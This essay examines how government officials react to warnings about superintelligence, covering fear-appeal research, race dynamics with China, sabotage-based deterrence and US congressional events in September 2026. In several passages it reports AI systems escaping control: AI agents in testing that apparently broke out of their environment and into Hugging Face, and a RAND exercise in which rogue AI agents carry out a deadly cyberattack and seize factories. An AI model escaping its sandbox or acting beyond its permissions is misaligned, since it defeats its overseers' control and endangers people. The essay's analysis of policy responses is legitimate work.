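Officials who say they have no power themselves are often right. A junior correspondent in a congressional office can't introduce a bill, and a backbencher can't make the government accept an amendment. Telling them they matter more than they think will sound like flattery. It is better to ask for something within their job, such as a note to the member or a question to a minister, or for an introduction to someone with more authority. A civil servant who can't publicly support a campaign may still be able to mention loss of control in advice to a minister.

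A briefer could find out why an official thinks nothing can be done by asking whether it would be enough if all of Parliament agreed with them tomorrow. An official who says yes is worried about Parliament or their own position in it. One who says no is worried about the technology or other countries, and the briefer can then ask what would change if China agreed too.

### Witte's model of fear

Psychologists and communication researchers have spent decades studying "fear appeals", messages that try to frighten people into doing something by describing what will happen if they don't. Kim Witte proposed the "extended parallel process model" in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), partly to explain why such messages sometimes fail. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, a shortened French version of an article from 2000, describe how it works:

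1. The listener judges the threat, asking how bad it would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious and likely, the listener becomes frightened, and the fear pushes them to look for a way out.
3. The listener then judges efficacy. This has two parts, "response efficacy", the belief that the recommended action would work, and "self-efficacy", the belief that one is able to carry it out.
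4. A listener who believes both tries to control the danger, usually by following the recommendation. A listener who doubts either one tries to control the fear instead.

People may control their fear by denying the danger, not thinking about it, or rejecting the message as manipulation. After a briefing on superintelligence, one official might call the danger science fiction, and another might never answer the follow-up email.

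Allen and Witte write that listeners fall back on past experience and earlier beliefs if the message includes nothing about efficacy. The remark about suicide videos fits this. Someone who has heard that AI could kill everyone, but not what to do about it, will naturally think of the last time government tried to control a technology.

In the model, threat and efficacy multiply:

motivation to deal with the danger = threat × efficacy

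Suppose an official rates the threat at 9 out of 10 and efficacy at 1, for a product of 9. A calmer colleague who rates both at 5 gets 25 and is more likely to act. If a briefer raises the first official's efficacy rating from 1 to 3, the product rises to 27. Raising the threat rating from 9 to 10 increases it only to 10.

Allen and Witte say that the two parts of efficacy add together, so an official's strong confidence in a law could make up for doubts about getting it passed. That doesn't quite match the steps above, in which doubting either that the law would work or that it could be passed is enough to turn the listener towards controlling their fear. The difference matters for someone like Frost, who seems to think guardrails would help but doesn't expect Congress to set them.

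The model also treats fatalism as low efficacy, not as a separate response. It predicts that an official who says nothing would help will next stop thinking about the danger or decide that it isn't real, so a fatalist could look like a sceptic a month later. But briefers should be careful with this idea. If they assume that every official who rejects the warning is secretly frightened, they can explain away any disagreement instead of considering whether it counts against the argument.

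### What the experiments found

Allen and Witte combined the results of more than a hundred articles. They report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Stronger fear appeals had small positive correlations with attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) and behaviour (0.15) that matched the message's recommendations. The correlation with defensive reactions such as denial and avoidance was slightly larger, at 0.20, and people who reacted defensively were less likely to follow the advice. These results support the idea that fear can lead people either to act on a warning or to react defensively.

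The model's central prediction had less support. If threat and efficacy multiply, fear should persuade people much more when efficacy is high. Allen and Witte found that each helped separately but found no significant interaction between them, a result they call inconclusive because they had few studies to test it with. They were also surprised that, when efficacy was low, frightening messages persuaded people more than mild ones. Even so, they end by advising health workers that strong fear appeals work only with equally strong efficacy messages and may otherwise backfire, which is a firmer warning than their results support.

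Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested the question on a larger collection of 248 samples and 27,372 people. The overall effect of fear appeals was *d* = 0.29, where *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who saw the more frightening message would score higher than a person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the fear made no difference.

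Frightening messages with a statement about efficacy had about twice the effect of those without one, but both kinds worked on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which appeals to fear reliably backfired. They also found no clear difference between moderate and high levels of fear in 21 samples (*d* = −0.05). A briefer who has already explained that AI might kill everyone probably gains little by describing the danger more vividly.

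The results behind these averages vary widely. In Smalec and Klingle's experiment on bulimia, the more frightening message worked very well when it came with encouragement about getting help (*d* = 1.40) and backfired when it didn't (−0.60), as Witte would predict. But each comparison included only 22 people. In Wurtele and Maddux's experiment on exercise, fear had its largest effect on people who received no efficacy message (1.42).

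*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two parts of efficacy separately, in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people.

| What the message includes | Effect of fear with it (*d*) | Effect of fear without it (*d*) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| A statement that the action works | 0.35 | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
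| A statement that the reader can do it | 0.29 | 0.31 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

These figures suggest that people need to hear that the action works (response efficacy), and that reassurance about their own ability to take it (self-efficacy) adds nothing. Most theorists in the field would find that surprising. The review *Sixty years of fear appeal research* concludes nearly the opposite, that information about coping matters most, "especially self-efficacy". Bigsby and Albarracín are cautious about their own result because only one of the 84 papers they analyzed varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy.

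Most of the figures in the table compare different experiments, so the messages with efficacy statements may have been better in other ways too. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore looked at 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information inside frightening messages. People who received encouraging information were much more likely to follow the advice than people who received none, or who read that the action was difficult or useless (*d* = 0.79). This is the best evidence that a frightening message should include something people can do, though it comes from only 15 papers.

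### Whether the model fits officials

Almost all of this research is about private choices. Of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, 202 concerned health, and 145 consisted of university students. Typical messages urged people to stop smoking, use condoms or get a vaccine. Neither collection has a category for AI or for people in public office.

Witte's two questions, whether the action works and whether I can do it, leave out a third that officials constantly face. They also have to ask whether everyone else will do their part, which was the subject of Frost's remark. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does, but an MP who votes for a law needs hundreds of colleagues to do the same, a government to enforce it and perhaps other countries to follow.

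The closest topic in the research is the environment, where one person's behaviour also makes little difference. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals had an effect of only 0.06 there, compared with 0.55 for cancer. This is weak evidence that fear does little when people can't solve a problem alone. The environmental figure rests on 11 comparisons, and the effect was also small, at 0.10, for dental hygiene, which people can manage alone.

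Doctors also have an advantage over briefers because they know the vaccine works. Nobody knows whether a treaty or a licensing law would prevent loss of control. In a health campaign, doubt about the vaccine is usually a mistake to correct, but an official who doubts a treaty or law would work may be making a sensible judgement about an untested policy. A briefer who promises success to keep up morale would be misleading that official.

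Officials have reasons to act other than confidence that acting will work. Voters may give a politician credit for trying, and blame one who admits to knowing about a danger and doing nothing. Ministers and defence committees also deal with frightening subjects as part of their job, so they may be less inclined to avoid them than students in an experiment. But officials can avoid a subject more easily, because they can decline a briefing without explaining why, while people in an experiment had to read whatever the researchers gave them. Allen and Witte raise the same problem with television, where viewers can change the channel.

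### A specific request

One way to prevent fatalism is to give officials something specific and feasible to do. García Martínez writes that one in three lawmakers publicly backed ControlAI's campaign "when presented with a clear ask". This doesn't show that the request made them more willing to act, because they couldn't have signed a statement they hadn't seen. A fair test would compare them with officials who heard the same explanation without a request, using an action open to both groups, such as later asking a question in Parliament. Her figure also doesn't show how many of the signatories had felt hopeless beforehand.

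The fear-appeal research gives indirect support and suggests how to improve the request. Briefers tend to stress that signing is easy. If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, briefers should spend more time explaining what a signature would achieve. In ControlAI's case, a signature encourages colleagues to sign, and a long enough list makes it harder for ministers to ignore their promise of binding regulation. A doubtful MP can then say which of those steps they don't believe.

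A small request, such as signing a statement, is easy for an official to grant but seems unlikely to stop superintelligence. A ban might do far more, but no backbencher can deliver one. A request can therefore fail because it looks useless or because it looks impossible, and making it smaller solves only the second problem. The briefer needs to explain how the small step makes the large one more likely. For a committee member, the steps might be calling witnesses, using their evidence to draft an amendment, and then finding out how many colleagues would vote for it.

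People are also easier to persuade to act once than to act repeatedly. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect size of 0.43 for messages recommending a one-time action, such as getting a vaccine, and 0.21 for those recommending a repeated one, such as exercise. An official needs to sign a statement only once, but controlling a technology takes years of bills, budgets and inspections. An official who signs and hears nothing more may feel that they have done their part, or may notice that nothing has changed and conclude after all that nothing can be done.

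Briefers can also create the hopelessness they are trying to dispel. Sanders opened his April panel by comparing AI to "a runaway train with no brakes", an image in which the passengers can do nothing. Another speaker, AI researcher David Krueger, described an "acute crisis" after three years of warnings had produced little government response. He may well be right, but an official could take this as proof that warnings don't work. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate in September 2026 that there was about a year left to act could also discourage officials, since most laws take longer than that. Sanders did at least finish with the examples of nuclear weapons and pandemics. After giving bad news about the past three years, a briefer could immediately explain what a government could still do this year and which part the official could start.

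## When a warning prompts a race or the use of force

Some officials become fatalistic and do nothing, but others act on the warning in ways the briefer never wanted. In the race response, an official treats a warning about a technology as a reason to build it before a rival does. Briefers say superintelligence could outwit every general, hacker and diplomat, and they mean this as a reason not to build it. But if such a system obeyed orders, it could give one government power over all the others. An official who assumes people will stay in control hears mostly about that power, and may decide to get it first.

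### The letter to Roosevelt

The usual precedent is the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard. The Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005) reprints it. Einstein wrote that scientists could almost certainly set off a nuclear chain reaction in uranium "in the immediate future", and that this might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type". He warned that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port and some of the surrounding land. He ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American research.

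Roosevelt's response to this warning was in keeping with Einstein's intentions. Einstein had asked the administration to stay in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help speed up the experiments, whereas people who warn about superintelligence mostly want governments to slow the technology down. The letter is therefore poor evidence that officials twist warnings, but it does show that uncertain information can be enough to interest a government in a new weapon. Einstein was unsure that the bomb would work, thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft, and had only hints about what Germany was doing.

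The race also started slowly. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, did not deliver the letter until 11 October because the outbreak of war in Europe had delayed him, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and provided $6,000 for research. The full industrial effort began only two years later, the day before Japan bombed Pearl Harbor. Two years of war must have been much of the reason for that effort, although people often credit the letter with launching the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the bomb.

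Einstein came to regret it, saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. He couldn't have known that in 1939, and the philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, judges the physicists' fear of a German bomb reasonable on the information they had. Bostrom also describes the regret of Richard Feynman, who thought he had been right to join the project but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Hitler had no bomb and that Germany could be beaten without one. As in this case, a government can start a race because of a rival and continue after the rival has dropped out.

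In summer 2026, more than 1,300 researchers called on the AI industry to slow down, deliberately echoing Einstein's letter, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. The letter is an awkward model for people who want a slowdown, since Einstein was asking for work to speed up.

### Losing to China

When a reporter asked President Trump about human extinction on 10 September 2026, he answered that his only concern was failing to win in AI. Sanger and Volz report that he then said the US was ahead of China "by a pretty good period", and talked about the state dinner he was planning for Xi Jinping.

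Three days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed into regulating AI, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he also told lawmakers not to panic and wanted them to meet with the heads of AI companies.

Trump and Johnson both put losing to China first, but Trump dismissed the danger itself, while Johnson objected to emergency legislation. Someone who takes extinction seriously could agree with Johnson that a law written in a few days might be a bad one. Concern about China was bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, accused Trump of ignoring the warnings, but he also demanded a classified briefing that would cover Chinese access to advanced chips as well as the testing of AI models.

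Neither answer is good evidence that a warning caused a race, because American politicians were already racing. Competition with China over AI was a rare point of agreement between the parties in August 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A warning can, however, make winning seem more important. An official who thought of AI as a source of economic growth may learn from a briefing that it could decide which country dominates the world.

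Officials may also keep the word "danger" but change what it refers to. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said that month that handling AI responsibly meant "not letting it fall into the hands of people who would do us harm". On that view, the danger is that hostile people will get AI, and the remedy is to make sure the right people have more of it. But his public remark may not reflect all of his office's concerns. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that most of the administration was "accelerationist", meaning that it wanted AI to develop as fast as possible, and named Cairncross's office and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the two exceptions most worried about an unchecked intelligence explosion.

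At least one briefer in Washington steers congressional staff away from talk of arms races and weapons, according to a friend's second-hand account. He talks instead about AI that nobody can control and developers who cut corners to keep up with one another. He does this because he found that staff who had heard the arms-race version from others were sometimes less worried about catastrophe and keener to build more AI to beat China. One staff member told him that the US simply needed to innovate as much as possible, and that safety shouldn't get in the way.

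The friend was paraphrasing and didn't say how many staff reacted like this. Those staff may have cared most about China before anybody mentioned an arms race. The advice is still sensible, because a briefer who calls superintelligence the ultimate weapon gives people a reason to want it. But following the advice won't stop officials from bringing up China. Wasil's contacts in Congress did so without prompting in 2023, so a briefer also needs an answer to the argument for racing.

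### The case for racing

An official can believe that superintelligence might escape human control and still think that their own country should build it first. If China will carry on whatever the US does, Americans are still in danger after the US stops, because a system that escapes from a laboratory in Beijing can reach them too. If the Chinese system doesn't escape, China's government gains an advantage that may be impossible to reverse.

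A lead could also make the technology safer. A country that is two years ahead can spend one of those years on tests, which a country two weeks ahead can't do. Being ahead also helps in negotiations, since a rival that expects to lose has more reason to accept limits on both sides. The physicists of 1939 support the case for racing more than Einstein's regret suggests. If they had refused to help, they would have been relying on Germany to fail, even though German scientists had discovered nuclear fission.

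Sanger and Volz describe the problem with China as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Whether the term fits depends on how dangerous officials think superintelligence is.

In an invented example, two American officials give the possible outcomes the same scores from 0 to 100. Everyone dying scores 0, Chinese dominance 40, nobody building superintelligence 90, and American dominance 100. If both countries build it, each is equally likely to finish first. One official thinks the chance that everyone dies is 5% if a single country builds it and 10% if both do, because haste makes mistakes more likely. The other takes the warning seriously and puts the chances at 20% and 30%. The table gives the average score for each official.

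| What the countries do | Official who thinks the risk is small | Official who thinks the risk is large |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 90 | 90 |
| Only the US builds | 95 | 80 |
| Both build | 63 | 49 |
| Only China builds | 38 | 32 |

The official who thinks the risk is small faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which building has the higher payoff whether China stops (95 against 90) or builds (63 against 38). For the official who thinks the risk is large, stopping has the higher payoff if China also stops (90 against 80), but building is still better if China builds (49 against 32).

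An official persuaded of the danger may still keep racing. The warning changes what the official would do if China stopped, but that matters only if the official thinks China might stop and has some way to check. A briefing that covers extinction but not verification is therefore incomplete.

Different numbers can change the result. If the official thought a race would push the risk above about 54%, stopping alone would be better even if China carried on. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be bad but bearable, and that extinction is in a different category, would also stop at a lower risk. Much of the disagreement between racers and briefers is about these numbers, which they seldom state.

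The weakest part of the case is the assumption that the country in front will spend its lead on safety.

 

A government that has justified a project by citing a rival will find it hard to pause when its own advisers say the rival is catching up. Bostrom adds that in military research generally, secrets leak, and they may leak faster as the gap between two countries grows. If they do, the leader's extra effort mostly speeds up both sides. He suggests that a leader might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. If Trump is right that the US is comfortably ahead, he has less reason to hurry than he implied.

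Talk of a race can also help bring one about. Chinese officials can read Johnson's remarks too, and if they conclude that the US will never stop, then according to the table they have the same reason to build.

### Air strikes on data centres

An official who believes the warning but doesn't trust a rival to stop may consider stopping the rival by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, openly proposed this in a 2023 article for *Time* magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train the most advanced AI, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every specialised chip sold. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should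 "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Yudkowsky also thought that countries should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. That follows if a training run will probably kill everyone, because a war that kills many people would then be the lesser evil. But he was far surer of that premise than most AI researchers are. A government that put the chance of extinction at 5% would be risking a nuclear war to prevent something that most likely wouldn't happen.

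Yudkowsky proposed that states enforce an international agreement, and he rejected racing as a response, writing that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool". However, the country he had in mind had never joined the agreement, so bombing it would be even harder to justify than bombing a country that had broken its promise.

The article reached the White House within days, but without the part about air strikes. On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from MIRI had said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked her, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter in the room. Jean-Pierre laughed too and complimented Doocy on his delivery. He replied that the warning sounded crazy, but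 asked whether it was.

Jean-Pierre never said whether she thought the claim Doocy quoted was crazy. Over three answers about AI, she referred five times to a "comprehensive process" that was already under way. People often retell the exchange as the White House laughing at extinction, which is a little unfair, because Doocy's deadpan question was funny. He had also quoted the conclusion without any of the argument, and an official who hears the claim that way has little to judge it by except how it sounds.

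Yudkowsky's proposal for air strikes shaped how some of the press received the article. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his own proposals could cause. The headline leaves out that he was accepting a risk of war, not recommending war, but a busy official is likely to remember the headline. That official may then suspect that a briefer asking for a modest reporting law wants something much more drastic later.

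After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney developed what became known as the "1 percent doctrine", which held that the government had to act on even a remote risk if the consequences were bad enough. Sanger and Volz mention it to show how little Washington is doing about AI, even though one senior safety researcher at Anthropic puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. The example is uncomfortable because the same administration invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. A briefer who asks officials to act on a small chance of catastrophe should say which actions that chance would justify and which it wouldn't.

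### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, proposed making the threat of force routine. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. One country starts a project that could produce superintelligence.
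2. Its rivals see a threat to their survival, because the country might lose control of the system or might keep control and use it against them.
3. The rivals threaten to sabotage the project, first by covert means or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by physically destroying the data centres.
4. The country expects to lose its investment and perhaps start a war, so it doesn't try.

The proposal suits officials who have no interest in loss of control, because it doesn't require convincing them that the machine might disobey. In the table above, the official who thinks the risk is small wants to build because being the only builder scores 95. If China would wreck the project before it finished, the official can't be the only builder, and leaving superintelligence alone looks better. For the same reason, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that working deterrence would slow both sides down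 instead of speeding them up as a race does.

Critics have mostly asked whether mutual sabotage could work. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, accepts that it is modelled on nuclear deterrence, but the two differ in an important way. Everyone notices a nuclear attack, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. With AI, a rival has to notice the research, judge how far it has got, and act before it succeeds.

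Countries may find it very hard to watch one another's progress toward superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that it would be harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. In satellite images, a data centre training a superintelligence may look much like one answering customers' questions, and a better algorithm wouldn't show up at all. A government could therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or bomb a harmless building if it doesn't.

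MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related assumption, that there is some point at which rivals can detect AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems. MIRI compares the proposal to Yudkowsky's line about air strikes, and the two are similar in that a state might bomb a computer centre that has harmed nobody. But Yudkowsky wanted an agreement first and no talk of national interests, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from rivalry between states and hope that fear will restrain them without an agreement.

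Defences against sabotage could also lead states to threaten more violent attacks. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better surveillance may make covert sabotage harder. If companies also learned to protect their projects from cyberattack, states would have only missile strikes left to threaten, and every crisis would begin at a high level of escalation.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation that often works for the government, object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the country trying to gain total power is the one acting unilaterally. It adds that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too. The reply is fair if the other country is seeking total power. But a country building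 superintelligence because it fears its rival will also call that self-defence, so an official can't use the argument to identify the aggressor.

### What fifty people chose in a simulated crisis

RAND has tried out such decisions on people who might have to make them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

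The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and favoured a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw that these responses were incompatible, since the US can't mobilise against China and ask for its urgent help at the same time.

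Once they knew the culprit was an AI, participants in all four exercises wanted to attack it but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In two exercises they disagreed about whether the government should encourage civilians to smash dangerous machines. In all four they said cooperation with China would be vital, and that the two governments should set up a private channel before anything happened.

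This is encouraging for briefers who worry that losing control of an AI will lead straight to war, because the participants directed force at the AI and sought their rival's help. But they did so only after the organisers had told them who was to blame. A real president might suspect China for weeks, and could send the fleet before anyone found out who was responsible. The participants also recognised this risk and asked for better ways to trace an attack.

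At least some participants in every exercise also argued that the US would need AI to defend itself against AI, and wanted plans for continuing to develop it during the attack. They may have been right, since human defenders might be too slow. But their response shows that even a disaster caused by AI wouldn't necessarily make officials want less AI or abandon the race to develop it.

Of the 50 participants listed, only 17 were current or former officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One exercise consisted entirely of officials, and another had one official among twelve participants. RAND chose people who worked on AI or national security or had shown an interest, so they were better prepared than most ministers would be. Smith and colleagues record which ideas came up but don't count how many people supported each one.

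The exercises also differed from a briefing because participants had just read about deaths in Los Angeles and didn't need persuading that there was a problem. An official who hears a warning about a system that doesn't exist yet has far more freedom to decide what kind of problem it is.

### Suspicion of the messenger

A government can also decide that the person giving the warning is the threat. The physicist Niels Bohr escaped German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the Manhattan Project. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb after the war. To prevent a race, he wanted Britain and the US to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, without explaining how to make it, so that the three countries could discuss controls while they were still allies.

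Bohr put this to Winston Churchill in London in May 1944. The meeting was short and went badly, and Churchill saw no reason to tell the Soviets anything. Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendlier hearing that August. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, rejecting the idea of telling the world about the project. They also agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated and to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill told his science adviser that Bohr ought to be confined.

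Churchill may have understood Bohr perfectly well. He had a secret that he thought would strengthen Britain, and a foreign scientist wanted him to share part of it with a dictator. Refusing was reasonable, though Soviet spies were already passing on information about the project, so he was protecting less than he thought. His suspicion of Bohr is harder to defend, since Bohr had taken his idea to Churchill and Roosevelt instead of acting on it himself. A briefer who recommends talking to Beijing about superintelligence is asking for something similar, and should expect some officials to question the briefer's loyalty.

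Bostrom describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having certain information makes a person a target or an object of dislike. He gives the example of Stalin's second wife, who was known to have misgivings about the purges and was found dead in her bedroom after a quarrel with Stalin in 1932.

In democracies, critics of AI companies face much milder treatment, mostly attacks on their motives. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, David Sacks dismissed his warnings as a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia blamed the cybersecurity industry for the new round of fear, according to Sanger and Volz.

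### Whether to warn governments at all

If warnings can start races, perhaps it is better not to draw governments' attention to some dangers. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for cases where merely drawing attention to a powerful idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public. For example, someone who wants to do harm can't investigate every possible method, so defenders who talk constantly about viruses show that person where to look.

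Bostrom was writing about adversaries, but a government choosing what to fund also has many options and limited time. Physicists had already published the discovery of fission when Einstein's letter gave Roosevelt a reason to single out uranium from the other matters before him. On this argument, a briefer who tells a defence minister that superintelligence could determine the course of the next century may persuade the minister to fund it.

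One reply is that silence would come too late. By September 2026 the president was answering questions about superintelligence in public, and AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Neither government would have been less interested if a few campaigners had stayed silent. The argument for silence is stronger in a country that has no large AI programme and whose leaders haven't yet thought of starting one.

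Silence can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy will infer that the idea is valuable. He also cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that secrecy gives power to insiders and that openness strengthens a country even in purely military terms. If the people worried about AI stopped talking to officials, officials would still hear from the companies selling it.

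Bostrom's most useful point for briefers is that some information is dangerous because it is incomplete, and that the remedy may be to provide more. An official who has learned that superintelligence would be powerful, but not why its makers might be unable to control it, has heard only the part of the warning that favours a race. A briefer can explain the risk of losing control without listing military uses or describing at length what the winner would gain. Bostrom separately notes that a vivid description can provoke reactions that a dry one does not, which is another reason to use plain language.

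Recent experience suggests that a show of AI's power can lead a government to consider limits on AI as well as to race. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked the federal government" with what it could do to computer security. The administration then signalled an interest in negotiating limits on AI with China, and in June Trump ordered some government oversight of how companies release their most advanced models. Three months later, Trump told a reporter who asked about extinction that he was worried about not winning.

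## How concern turns into action, or fails to

An official who believes the warning, and wants neither to give up nor to race, can't do much alone. In a legislature, other people usually decide which bills get hearings and votes. Those people may not share the official's worry, or may be busy with an election. All of these obstacles hindered the dozens of members of Congress who demanded action on AI within a few days of one another in September 2026, and they didn't get a law.

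### Washington, 8 to 15 September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, after four months there, and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that by that Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

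The House was due to sit for only four more days before the elections of 3 November. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, which would have given the House more time, but Speaker Mike Johnson opposed emergency action. He planned to take up a narrow bill about data centres the following week. Many Democrats were already describing AI as a job for 2027, when they might have a majority. That was realistic, but it also let them sound urgent without agreeing on a bill.

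On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him the same weekend, according to The Straits Times. The essay gave opponents of regulation a new argument, that companies willing to slow down don't need Congress to make them, though it ought to have helped the members who wanted a law. Three days later Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to. He also thought the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

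Company heads also agreed less than they appeared to, so senators had no single industry position to consider. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee on a bipartisan bill. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the talks might leave the industry to regulate itself (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

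When Congress returned on Monday 14 September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. This was a sensible first step, since senators would otherwise have to rely on press reports and the AI companies. However, he led the minority, and only the administration could tell senators what it knew. President Trump posted the same day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

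Senate Republicans didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on Tuesday, several of them told Roll Call. John Barrasso, the party's whip, saw no proposal that was ready for a vote and pointed to other priorities. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would get "any traction". His doubt was more discouraging than another senator's would have been, because he has the most influence over what the Senate votes on. Five days earlier, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had written that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as that week. By Wednesday, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window to act before the elections "essentially shut".

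### The closed briefing of 16 September

Senator Bernie Sanders had invited his colleagues to a private one-hour briefing that Wednesday afternoon. Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that the speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no AI company had a speaker on the schedule.

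Cotra was an unusual choice because she could describe a real case of AI systems ignoring their limits, while most briefers have to ask officials to imagine one. In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who investigated.

The meeting was a briefing, not a hearing, so nobody took minutes or gave evidence under oath, and the public knows about it only from what people said afterwards. NBC News reported on it the next day, and other outlets repeated its account. Republicans controlled the Senate timetable, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator who came, according to HuffPost Greece (2026), which cites NBC. Sanders had invited both parties, but he was also about to propose a ban on superintelligence, and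 some Republicans may have expected him to use the meeting to campaign for it.

Hinton told reporters afterwards that AI had begun to design better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed it down, according to NDTV Profit (2026). He called the Hugging Face breach a "little Chernobyl" and said Congress had about a year to act. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said AI agents were beginning to replicate and time had almost run out to gain real control over them.

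Kennedy described the danger as AI ceasing to be a tool under human control and becoming an independent species through repeated self-improvement. This is close to Hinton and Tegmark's argument, and it includes the loss of control that officials often leave out. So at least one Republican had understood the warning and believed it enough to propose a law.

Kennedy tried to get his AI Emergency Button Act passed the same day. It would require every advanced AI model sold in the US to have a "kill switch", which the company, not the government, would operate. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip the usual steps if no senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The News headline *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes this sound like a vote, but a single objection was enough to block the request.

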